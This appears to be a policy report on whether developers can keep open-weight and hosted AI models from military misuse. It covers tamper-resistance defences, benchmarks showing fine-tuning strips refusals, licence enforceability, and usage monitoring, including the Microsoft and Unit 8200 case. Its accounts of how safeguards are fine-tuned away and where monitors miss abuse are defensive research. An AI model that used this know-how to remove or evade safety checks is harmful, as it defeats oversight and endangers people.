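Two 2026 methods leave the knowledge alone and try to make harmful training slow. Both rely on the mathematics of how a model's error changes as its weights move. For simple problems, a standard result guarantees that after t steps the squared distance to the best weights has shrunk to at most

(1 − 1/κ)^t

of its starting value. The condition number κ compares the direction in which the error curves most sharply with the direction in which it curves least. If κ is 10, less than 0.003% of the squared distance remains after 100 steps. If κ is 10,000, the formula guarantees only that no more than 99% remains. Earlier researchers therefore tried to make κ as large as possible for harmful data.

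Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, point out a gap in this reasoning. A poor guarantee doesn't prove that training will be slow. The customer may still make rapid progress if the error falls steeply near the released weights. For a small step of length ρ in the steepest direction, the error on harmful data falls by about

ρ‖∇L_H(θ)‖

where the second factor is the steepness of that error at the current weights. Their method, BECON, reduces this steepness as well as increasing κ, while trying to leave the model easy to train for ordinary purposes. They present it as a way to slow harmful fine-tuning, not to prevent it, and the protection depends on how much training the adversary can afford.

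Rosati and colleagues developed SpecDef, a method that rewrites some of a model's weights so that it gives the same answers as before but tends to break down when somebody trains it further. On a model with 20 billion weights, the rewriting took less than 15 seconds. In tests, the protected models usually broke down before they learned the harmful task. However, SpecDef would not suit a ministry that wants to fine-tune, because it obstructs all training, harmful or not.

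Rosati and colleagues also proved a limit on their own method and a broad class of similar ones. An adversary who knows enough can restore normal training speed with effort that rises only in proportion to the size of the model. Rosati's team concludes that these methods give limited security against a skilled opponent, and believes the proof covers any defence that works by prolonging harmful training. Nguyen and colleagues read the proof more narrowly, as a limit on defences that rely on curvature alone. A developer choosing a safeguard for military customers should adopt the broader reading, since a ministry can hire people with the necessary knowledge.

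### Independent testing: TamperBench

Researchers who invent a defence usually choose the attacks they test it on. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that even the best defences last only several hundred. The paper's benchmark applies the same tests to every model.

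They used it on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, five of which had extra defences. The benchmark includes nine kinds of tampering, two of which use harmless data to imitate honest customisation. For each model and each kind of tampering, a program tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most damaging one. Another program scored the tampered model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An attack counted only if the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than 10%. Without this rule, some models appeared very harmful when they had just become incompetent.

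Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. TAR did best in the worst case, cutting one Llama model's score from 0.88 to 0.76, but the model's score on the general test fell from about 0.45 to 0.18 even before any tampering, a loss few customers would accept. Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models, and most of them failed. Larger models were no safer. In a smaller trial, the version of Llama with 70 billion weights scored 0.93 after tampering, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version.

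The results were better against a weak attacker. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of the data harmful, a carefully adjusted version of a defence called Booster reduced one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but another's only from 0.56 to 0.41. A well-meaning customer with a few bad examples in its data looks more like this weak attacker than a determined one.

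TamperBench measured refusals. It did not test models that lack dangerous knowledge, so its results don't contradict those of O'Brien and colleagues.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a rich adversary could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an adversary that has technical experts, a strong training system, specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but cannot train a comparable model from scratch.

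They trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, with OpenAI's own methods. This training brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero with little loss of ability. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, using expert data and a web browser for biology and 264 practice challenges for hacking.

In biology, the altered model scored slightly higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of the company's four tests and lower on the other three. It generally did slightly better than the other open-weight models in the comparison, though Wallace and colleagues had not given those models the same extra training. In hacking, it never beat o3, and neither model could complete the simulated network break-ins without hints.

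OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" capability in either area. For biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

OpenAI's case for release therefore depended on what the model could not do even after its refusals were gone. That is a sounder basis for releasing weights than expecting refusals to survive, but it may not last. Wallace and colleagues warn that if progress continues, even small open-weight models may reach "High", and that a series of releases could add up to a lot of risk even if each adds only a little. A threshold for novices is also of limited use in judging the risk from an armed force, whose scientists might get more out of the same model.

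The test also suggested that developers must remove nearly all of the training data on a subject to keep a model from learning it. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly by half when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability and no such cut, and found no substantial difference in biology.

### When the customer is an armed force

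Most of these studies assume an opponent with less money than a defence ministry. Maiwald and colleagues found that the cost of restoring a protein model's missing ability rose somewhat faster than the model's size. If restoring a missing ability to a language model a hundred times larger than their biggest model cost a thousand times as much, the bill would be about $80,000, which any defence ministry could afford.

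Researchers also tend to exclude opponents who can train a model from scratch or distil one. Rosati and colleagues exclude both. Yet Singapore's defence laboratory has trained a new model with Mistral, and Chinese military researchers have trained defence systems on the outputs of American models.

O'Brien and colleagues place more hope in the scarcity of data. They accept that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can cheaply run thousands more. But someone has to collect the documents, and the datasets and tests they relied on cost over $200,000 to make. Material on real weapons would be harder to obtain. This is a serious obstacle for a small group, but how much it hinders an armed force depends on the subject, because the force may already have the documents in its own archives.

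Some militaries may be glad to keep the safeguards, such as an ally that tunes a model to summarise maintenance records. Some of the research is already useful for these customers. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a model on ordinary text, the knowledge they had filtered out of its original training data did not return. Booster sometimes preserved safeguards when the fine-tuning data included a small amount of harmful material. A developer could supply a model protected in these ways, along with safety tests, and ask the customer to run the tests after each round of tuning.

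Biological weapons are the best candidate for a limit that survives fine-tuning. Most states have renounced them by treaty, so a ministry can hardly object if a model lacks the knowledge to make them. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works on this knowledge because it is precise and comes from a small share of documents. The data needed to restore it by fine-tuning is scarce outside specialist laboratories. A state with a secret weapons programme would have both the data and the scientists, so a filter would barely slow it down, but it would also have less need of the model's help. The filter mainly serves to keep the knowledge from everyone else who might get hold of the weights.

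Some armed forces also have legitimate reasons to want this knowledge, such as defending troops against disease and biological attack. The developer usually can't make an exception for them. It has to filter the data before training, probably long before it knows who its military customers will be, and every user then gets the same filtered model. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that could help, in which the developer trains the dangerous knowledge into a small part of the weights that it can later remove. It could give most customers the model without that part and let an ally's biodefence laboratory use the full model on the developer's computers.

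**Offensive hacking** is much harder to filter out because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Wallace and colleagues found that their altered model failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, rather than ignorance of hacking. Developers work to remove those weaknesses from every new model. The original gpt-oss also never refused a request in the hacking tests, so it had no refusals to preserve.

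Targeting is even harder to guard against, because a model finds a truck in a drone picture with the same general vision it would use to find one in a holiday photograph, and a developer can't remove that ability without ruining the model for everybody. Commercial models marked targets in Vals AI's tests before any fine-tuning, and an armed force can add thousands of labelled images from its own operations. Filtering the training data could even increase the danger, since a model that had read nothing about ambulances, field hospitals or the law of war would be less able to recognise what it must not strike.

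In targeting, a developer would most like to preserve a habit of caution. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data can't secure such habits, because they don't depend on a few precise facts. They examined models that other researchers had trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed, and found that these were not consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones. The other defences are meant to preserve the habit of refusing, but TamperBench shows how easily a determined customer can remove it. A developer that wants a foreign military's model to stay cautious about targets has to get the military to agree to keep it that way, or keep the weights itself.

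## Does a licence that forbids military use bind a foreign military?

A licence can bind a foreign military that accepted it, but a developer would struggle to enforce it against a defence ministry that ignored it. Some developers no longer restrict military use. Where a ban remains, it mostly affects organisations that have reasons to stay on good terms with the developer, such as defence contractors and friendly governments.

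### What the licences prohibit

The best-known ban is in Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which prohibits activities that risk death or bodily harm and lists "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" as its first examples. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* has the same words. The *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* makes that model's acceptable use policy part of the licence, so a user who breaks the policy also breaks the licence.

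The wording is open to dispute. A ministry that fine-tuned Llama to answer soldiers' questions about pay could argue that this put nobody at risk of harm. Meta could reply that, under its policy, military use is risky in itself.

Another clause in the Llama 4 policy deals more directly with fine-tuning by forbidding users to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". A military would break this rule by deliberately training away the model's refusals, but probably not by weakening them accidentally, which can happen even when it trains on harmless data.

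Meta has since released models on other terms. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta published a smaller model in August 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Amanda Brock, who runs the industry group OpenUK, called this "markedly different from Llama, from a licensing perspective" (Saini, *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, 2026). Meta's largest recent open model has its own licence. Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), describes "limited commercial terms" and extra safety training but does not mention military use.

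Google has also moved to Apache 2.0 for its newer Gemma models, and *Gemma 4* (2026) cites the licence's "well-understood terms for modification, reuse, and further development". Earlier Gemma models came with the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which covered altered versions as well as the originals and was directed at illegal and harmful acts, not at armed forces as such.

| Licence | Models released under it | Limit on military use |
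|---|---|---|
| Llama licences | Llama 2, 3 and 4 | Prohibited, with exceptions that Meta grants |
| Apache 2.0 | Muse Glimmer, Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3, gpt-oss | None |
| MIT | DeepSeek R1 | None |
| Modified MIT | Kimi K2 | None, though very large commercial products must display the model's name |
| DeepSeek's original model licence | DeepSeek V2, and V3 as first released | Prohibited "in any way" |
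| Mistral Research License | Mistral Large 2 | Non-commercial research only; other uses need a separate licence from Mistral |
| BigScience Open RAIL-M | Various research models | None by name |

Apache 2.0 grants everyone a "perpetual, worldwide" and "irrevocable" right to copy and alter the work, and the MIT licence lets people deal in the software "without restriction". EdgeRunner built its military models on two Apache-licensed models from OpenAI and Mistral, so it didn't need either company's permission.

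The Chinese developers have been at least as permissive as the American ones. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) lists Alibaba's early Qwen licence among those with no use policy, and Alibaba released Qwen3 under the Apache licence in 2025. DeepSeek once prohibited military use but dropped the ban in January 2025, when it released R1 under the MIT licence. A foreign army that wants a capable model without legal complications can therefore choose one of these models.

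Responsible-AI licences let people share a model freely but forbid certain uses. BigScience (2022), a collaborative research project, wrote one of the most widely copied. These licences don't necessarily restrict armies. The standard versions forbid uses such as giving medical advice. A project can add its own military ban, as ccBT, a small file-sharing program, has done.

### ChatBIT and Meta's exceptions

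The best-documented breach of a ban on military use came from China. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters article, described a June 2024 paper by six researchers at three institutions, two of which belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers had fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion weights on 100,000 military dialogue records. They called the result ChatBIT and meant it to gather and process intelligence and to inform operational decisions. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

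The paper reported that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4. It didn't explain how the researchers measured performance or whether the army was using the system. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's abilities.

Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". *Chinese researchers use Meta's Llama model for military applications* reports that another spokesperson called the use of old Llama models "irrelevant". These responses are hard to reconcile, because if the use made no difference, it is unclear what the ban was meant to protect.

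The 100,000 records were enough to change how Llama behaves, though perhaps not to teach it much about war. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called that number "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most such models. But Llama had already had that training, and fine-tuning needs far less data.

Besides the ChatBIT paper, Pomfret and Pang found one in which two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a company the US government links to the PLA, described using Llama 2 to train "airborne electronic warfare interference strategies". Another paper described using Llama in police intelligence work.

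Three days after the Reuters report, Meta said American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. *Meta Now Allows Military Agencies to Access Its AI Software* reported that the exception also covered similar agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Kaplan's announcement in 2025 extended it to more allies in Europe and Asia. Agreements with defence contractors usually take longer than three days to arrange, so ChatBIT probably affected the timing of the first exception more than the decision itself.

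Meta made these exceptions without changing the ban itself, and its 2025 Llama 4 policy still prohibits military use in the same words as before. The German and Chinese militaries can therefore download the same model under the same prohibition, but only the German military has Meta's permission to disregard it.

### Proving use and acceptance

To sue a defence ministry that had fine-tuned Llama without permission, Meta would first need evidence. In the ChatBIT case, the researchers supplied it by naming the model in a published paper. A ministry that keeps its work secret would publish no such paper, and Meta would have no logs to check.

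Even the ChatBIT evidence is incomplete. Pomfret and Pang identify the model as Llama 2 but give its release date as February 2023, when Meta released the original Llama; Llama 2 came out that July. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* calls it "Llama-13B", which could be either. The two models had different licences, so Meta would have to establish which one the researchers used before it could say which terms they broke. It would also have to choose whom to sue. The ChatBIT paper shows that researchers at military institutes built a chatbot, but it does not show that the defence ministry used it.

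Next, Meta would have to show that the ministry agreed to the terms. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) examines this problem under American law. Anyone who downloads Llama from Meta's official pages must click to accept the licence, and American courts usually treat that as a contract. But other people often repost models with the terms changed or missing. A ministry that downloaded a reposted copy, or received the weights on a drive, may never have agreed to the licence. If a junior researcher clicked to accept, the ministry could argue that he had no authority to commit the state.

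In March 2023, Meta sent takedown notices to unofficial sites hosting the first Llama model. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta eventually gave up as the copies spread and people contested the notices.

### Whether copyright protects the weights

Copyright would solve much of the acceptance problem because it applies even to people who never signed anything. Someone who copies a protected work without permission infringes the owner's rights, wherever the copy came from. Open-source licences usually rely on this. The owner permits copying on certain conditions, and anyone who breaks them loses that permission.

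Henderson and Lemley, law scholars at Princeton and Stanford, think American copyright probably doesn't cover model weights. One reason is that the US Copyright Office requires a human author who exercises creative control over the work. Developers choose the training data and the method, but an automatic process sets each of the billions of numbers. Another reason is that copyright doesn't protect a procedure or method of operation, and weights are essentially instructions for turning an input into an output.

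A developer could reply that courts protect ordinary software in its machine-readable form, which is also a string of numbers. Henderson and Lemley answer that a programmer wrote the code that was compiled into those numbers, whereas nobody wrote the weights.

Meta might instead claim copyright in its selection of training data, but much of that data is other people's work, collected automatically. It could more plausibly claim copyright in the software that runs the model, but this would help little because a user can run the weights with different software. Henderson and Lemley also mention that a developer who argued that its weights contain protected text would strengthen the case of authors and publishers who are suing AI companies for copying their work.

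Even if Meta holds copyright in the weights, breaking the ban on military use might not infringe it. American courts distinguish between a condition of a copyright licence and a separate promise, which the owner can enforce only as a contract. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment*, a 2010 case about software that played a computer game automatically, an appeals court held that breaking a term infringes copyright only if the term is connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. Meta could argue that fine-tuning involves making copies, but a court might treat the ban as an ordinary promise because it restricts what the model is used for.

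### Contract claims and derivative models

Without copyright, a developer has to rely on the contract. In the United States, federal copyright law overrides ("preempts") contract claims that would create something like copyright where none exists, but courts disagree about how far this rule goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that a simple contract between two parties could generally stand. The federal appeals court in New York took a stricter view in 2022, when it rejected a claim against Google by Genius, a song lyrics website whose terms forbade copying the lyrics even though Genius did not own them.

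Llama's licence is governed by California law and assigns disputes to California courts, where the law is unsettled. In 2024 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled against the social media company X, which had sued a business for collecting public posts in breach of X's terms. He objected that X was using mass-market terms to create a private copyright system.

A ban on military use has a better chance of holding up in court than most licence terms. Henderson and Lemley think courts will be most sceptical of clauses that stop competitors from using a model's output, since these closely resemble copyright. A restriction on the purpose of use raises questions of public safety instead. Henderson and Lemley also expect specific terms to do better than vague ones, which is a reason to write "selecting targets for attack" instead of "military applications". The ban's distance from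 copying helps it here, but also makes it harder to enforce through copyright.

Fine-tuning creates a further gap. If a contractor accepts the Llama licence, tunes the model and gives the result to an army, only the contractor has a contract with Meta. As Henderson and Lemley write, "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't." Developers try to close the gap by extending their terms to derivative models. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, for example, let users add their own terms to a modified model only if these do not conflict with Google's. Such a clause gives Google a claim against a contractor that breaks it, but it can't by itself create an agreement between Google and the army.

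### Courts, immunity and remedies

A defence ministry that never accepted the licence hasn't accepted its clause choosing California courts. Courts in the ministry's own country could hear the case, but they are unlikely to order their military to comply with an American company's licence. If Meta won in California, it might well have to ask those same courts to enforce the judgment.

State immunity is another obstacle, though not an absolute one. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 generally stops American courts from hearing cases against foreign states and their agencies, with exceptions for states that waive immunity and for some commercial activity. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the Supreme Court held that whether an act is commercial depends on its nature, not its purpose. The Court gave the example of a contract to buy army boots or even bullets, which it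 considered commercial. Accepting a software licence looks similar, because private companies do it too.

But the activity also needs a sufficient link to the United States. Argentina had failed to make payments due in New York, and the court accepted this as a direct effect in the United States. An army that fine-tunes a free model at home has no such payment to make, so Meta would have to show some other direct effect there. The ministry could also argue that the dispute is really about how it runs its armed forces, which is a sovereign matter.

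Even if Meta won a judgment, it might struggle to enforce it. The same Act separately protects foreign states' property, especially property used for military purposes, so Meta probably could not seize a ministry's computers even if they were in the United States.

If the US Army tuned a French developer's model under a licence that barred military use, the developer could not rely on copyright to make the Army delete the tuned model. Section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code lets a copyright owner sue the US government for money but not for an order to stop. The same rule covers contractors acting with the government's authorisation.

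Meta would also struggle to find a useful remedy. It gave the model away, so it lost no sales, and any other loss would be hard to value in money. It could seek a court order to stop the foreign military from using the model, but someone would have to check that the military had obeyed. It could end the licence, but every copy would still work. As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms. They add that AI companies have a reason not to sue. Many train on material collected from other people's websites, sometimes against those sites' terms, so a ruling in favour of strict terms could later be used against them.

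The developer can reduce most of these problems by signing a contract with the ministry before handing over the weights. The ministry's signature proves acceptance, and the contract can name a court, waive immunity and set a sum payable for a breach. Judge Alsup distinguished the terms X imposed on the public from "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties", which suggests that a negotiated agreement would also be less likely to be preempted. However, the developer still has to discover the breach, and a ministry doesn't need to sign a demanding contract for one model if it can download a similar one under the Apache licence.

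### What a ban achieves without a court

Contractors have more to lose than armies do from breaking a licence. A company like Lockheed Martin has assets that an American court can reach, lawyers who read licences and a reputation to protect. It may also need Meta's help with the next model. Henderson and Lemley accept that terms can influence corporate users, who would prefer to avoid a long lawsuit, and they cite research showing that people feel they should keep to a contract even if no court would enforce it. Meta's exceptions for defence contractors also suggest that the ban influenced them, because Meta would have had much less reason to announce that they could use Llama if they had felt free to ignore it.

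A ban can affect a foreign army indirectly, because many armed forces depend on outside companies to tune and maintain software, and those companies may choose another model or ask permission. An army with its own engineers, like the researchers who built ChatBIT, doesn't need such companies. The ban therefore restricts allies who buy from established contractors more than rivals who don't, which is close to the opposite of what Meta would want. This is a reasonable argument for the exceptions, since enforcing the ban against NATO members mainly puts them at a disadvantage if the PLA ignores it anyway.

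A ban also puts the developer's position on record. Montgomery could call the PLA's use unauthorised only because Meta had prohibited it in advance. If Meta had released the model under Apache, the licence would have allowed the same use, and Meta could have said only that it disapproved. The record is more convincing if the developer acts on breaches. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reported that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them.

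Henderson and Lemley warn that restrictive terms can also discourage honest researchers while doing little to stop bad actors. Read literally, Meta's rule against removing safety measures covers much of the research into whether safeguards survive fine-tuning, and a university's lawyers may take that rule more seriously than a foreign army would.

Meta's critics see the exceptions as evidence that its limits are negotiable. *Meta Now Allows Military Agencies to Access Its AI Software* argued that the decision appeared to contravene the company's own policy, which listed military use alongside terrorism and human trafficking. Nobody expects Meta to make exceptions for those two. Its exception for military use showed either that it had never considered military use wrong in the same way, or that it had changed its mind when its own government became the customer.

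The criticism is fair about the wording. A rule that armed forces need the developer's permission would be consistent, and many people would think it right to arm a democracy and refuse a dictatorship. But Meta wrote a ban on a kind of use and now applies it only to certain users. A foreign ministry can learn from the exceptions which governments Meta is willing to help, but much less about what Meta thinks any army, including an allied one, should not do with a model. A developer that wanted its limits to carry moral weight could name a few specific uses, such as letting a model choose human targets without review, and refuse them to its own government too. It would probably lose some business, but other governments would have better reason to believe that the limits were based on more than political alliances.

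## Can a developer detect and stop misuse by a military customer?

A developer can usually stop a military customer from misusing a model that runs on the developer's own computers, or on those of a cloud company willing to act. Detecting the misuse is harder. In the best-documented case, Microsoft cut off services to an Israeli intelligence unit in September 2025, but only after journalists reported what the unit was doing. By then the unit had reportedly moved its data elsewhere.

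### Enforcement on a hosted service

Enforcement starts before the customer has an account, when the host checks who the customer is, who owns it and what it wants the model for. A defence ministry that signs up in its own name is easy to identify, though the host may not learn which of its units will use the model. A military that expects to be turned away can get access through a contractor, a subsidiary or a reseller.

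The result also depends on how the host defines a forbidden customer. The OECD's *OpenAI and Google Supply AI Models to Blacklisted Chinese Firms* (2026) summarises reports that OpenAI and Google served Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon has blacklisted all three parent companies for alleged military ties, but the sales were legal. A host that checks only where customers are based, and not who owns them, would accept these subsidiaries.

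When the customer uploads its fine-tuning examples, software screens them for harmful content. This works poorly for a military customer. Harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals, so data that passes the screening doesn't guarantee a safe model. Much legitimate military data also looks dangerous, so a filter that rejected every text about explosives would reject a bomb disposal manual.

The host can learn more by sending the same harmful requests to the model before and after tuning and comparing the replies. This reveals a loss of refusals, whatever caused it. But a ministry may have tuned the model specifically to make it refuse less, so the host needs two sets of requests, one that the ministry has agreed reasons to make and one that the model should refuse from any customer. The second set would have detected the wider loss of refusals in EdgeRunner's military model.

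Once the model is in use, software scans prompts and replies for signs of abuse. Most alarms will be false if abuse is rare. The share of alarms that are real is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of requests that break the rules, r is the share of those that the software catches, and f is the share of permitted requests that it flags by mistake. Suppose a ministry sends 100,000 requests a day and 20 of them break the rules. If the software catches 90% of the bad requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will raise 18 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% will be real. With a military customer f could easily be higher, because so much ordinary work concerns weapons and attacks. At 5%, only about one alarm in 280 would be real. Somebody has to read the flagged requests to tell them apart.

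The software can also miss abuse altogether, as it did in Vals AI's drone-targeting tests.

If the host finds a violation, it can respond in stages. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the company may warn a customer, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate its access. Suspension is a strong measure against a customer with a tuned model because the weights stay with the host, so the customer loses its adapted version at once. But the customer still has its training examples and can use them to tune another company's model or an open-weight one.

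### What secrecy does to these checks

Armed forces often want more secrecy than an ordinary customer, and each kind of secrecy removes different checks.

| Check | Hosted, but no content retained | Classified network | Customer's own premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on the customer | Still possible | Possible, but the developer may not learn the unit or the mission | Possible before delivery |
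| Screening of training data | By software during the training job, with no later review | Only if the government admits the developer's software or cleared staff | Lost, unless the customer shares the data |
| Testing of the tuned model | Still possible, because the host supplies the questions | Only with the government's agreement | Only if the customer agrees |
| Monitoring of use | By software as requests arrive, with no record for people to review | Only if the government admits the developer's software or cleared staff | Lost |
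| Warning and suspension | Possible, on thinner evidence | Depends on the contract and on who runs the computers | The developer can end support and updates, but the model keeps running |

Under a no-retention contract, the host deletes prompts and replies, or never stores them. Microsoft's "modified" monitoring is a version of this. The most serious loss is the host's ability to see patterns. A single request to translate a phone call or list the people mentioned in it is harmless, but thousands of such requests about the residents of one city could amount to mass surveillance. Software that judges each request separately and keeps nothing will probably miss that. The host still has billing records, which show how much the customer uses and when.

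On a classified network, the developer's staff need security clearances to see anything, and clearance rules may forbid them to tell their own managers what they see. *Our agreement with the Department of War*, published by OpenAI, argues that the company's deal with the Pentagon has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, and criticises other laboratories for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. OpenAI was defending its own contract against a competitor's, but the criticism is sound, because a usage policy is only a promise from the customer if the developer can't check compliance. A foreign government also has less reason than the Pentagon to give American engineers access to its secrets.

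A developer normally cannot see how a customer uses its model on the customer's own servers. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged this about its own software in a statement on its work for Israel. It also could not see the Israeli defence ministry's work on clouds run by other companies.

### What the usage policies prohibit

The four largest American providers differ in what they ban and in how openly they make exceptions for governments.

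| Company | Weapons | Surveillance | Exceptions for governments | Excluded countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy in force since November 12, 2026 | Bans designing, making or operating them, including targeting software | Bans tracking people without their consent, including for battlefield management | Can agree different limits by contract | Bans access that breaks its list of supported regions; no commercial access for China or Beijing-controlled firms |
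| OpenAI | October 2025 policy, since replaced, banned developing, buying or using them | Will not support mass domestic surveillance | October 2025 policy required prior approval for national security and intelligence use | Does not offer its services in China, but served Singapore units of Chinese companies |
| Google | Dropped its general pledge against weapons work in February 2025 | Dropped its pledge against surveillance that violates international norms at the same time | Pentagon may reportedly use its models for "any lawful government purpose" | Also served the Singapore units |
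| Microsoft | Bans uses that inflict harm on people | Bans mass surveillance of civilians | Occasionally gives special access outside its standard terms | Sells worldwide, within sanctions and export law |

Anthropic's rules are the most detailed. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* says the current version took effect on November 12, 2026. Anthropic bans software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement" and forbids customers to put weapons on drones. It does not ban any industry outright, so an army could use Claude to schedule vehicle repairs. The policy also covers customers who use Claude through a cloud company or reseller, and it forbids training other models on Claude's output without permission.

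The exception for governments could undo much of this. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. The wording isn't limited to the American government, and a foreign ministry's legal authorities come from its own country's law, which may permit surveillance or targeting that Anthropic would otherwise forbid. The protection therefore depends on Anthropic's judgement in each negotiation. Anthropic will sometimes hold out. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reported that the Pentagon left the company out of agreements for classified networks over a dispute about such restrictions.

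OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) banned "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons". The same version required national security customers to get OpenAI's approval in advance, according to ConductAtlas' *Usage Policies*. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon is more permissive about weapons. It prohibits using OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons, but this prohibition does not cover weapons that a person directs.

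The word "domestic" also leaves a gap. OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships rule out mass domestic surveillance. That protects a country's residents from their own government, but it might not protect people across a border. A foreign army that used a model to sift the phone calls of a population under its occupation could argue that the surveillance was not domestic. Microsoft's ban is not limited to domestic surveillance, which mattered in the Israeli case.

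Google's agreement with the Pentagon is similar. According to a Fudan University analysis that cites Reuters, it includes wording against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision. But Google reportedly can't veto lawful government decisions about operations. If the Pentagon and Google disagreed over whether supervision was appropriate, the Pentagon's view would probably prevail.

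Microsoft's ban on harm is so broad that it is hard to take literally. The company sells to many defence ministries, which exist partly to harm enemies. In practice, it has enforced a narrower rule against mass surveillance of civilians.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets jointly reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit, was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. It traced the project to a late 2021 meeting where the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, won support from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for a separate, customised area within Azure.

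Unit 8200's own servers could store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, while Microsoft's Azure let it store those of millions of people. Sources said the target was "a million calls an hour". Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several others said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. The leaked documents suggested that Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, or roughly 200 million hours of audio, though it is unclear how much of this belonged to the unit.

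Microsoft and the journalists' sources disagree about what the company knew. According to +972 Magazine, engineers from both sides were in daily contact, and the unit told Microsoft it intended to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including top secret material. One intelligence source said Microsoft's Israeli executives could easily have guessed the purpose, since they knew the files were audio and the unit had run out of space. Microsoft replied that it had never been aware of the surveillance and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation*, Microsoft says Nadella did not know what kind of data the unit meant to store. Even by Microsoft's account, the company built a customised system for an intelligence agency without establishing what the agency would store in it.

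Microsoft had already published the results of a first investigation in May 2025, after press reports and protests by its employees. That investigation, an internal review with further fact-finding by an outside firm, included interviews with dozens of employees and found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. The Guardian's article gave the company specific claims to check, and on August 15 Microsoft announced a second review, to be conducted by the American law firm Covington & Burling with technical help from a consultancy.

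Smith (2025), Microsoft's president, explains in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators never opened the ministry's files because Microsoft does not access customers' content in this kind of investigation. They used Microsoft's own business records instead, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. From these they learned how much Azure storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services, but they could not establish what was on the recordings or what the unit did with them. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

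This evidence was enough for Microsoft to act, and on September 25, 2025, Smith announced that the company had disabled specified subscriptions belonging to a unit of the ministry, including cloud storage and AI services. A developer suing over a licence would have to prove a violation in court, but here the burden of proof moved to the customer. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* recounts that the company gave the ministry's representatives a chance to show that their use was consistent with its terms.

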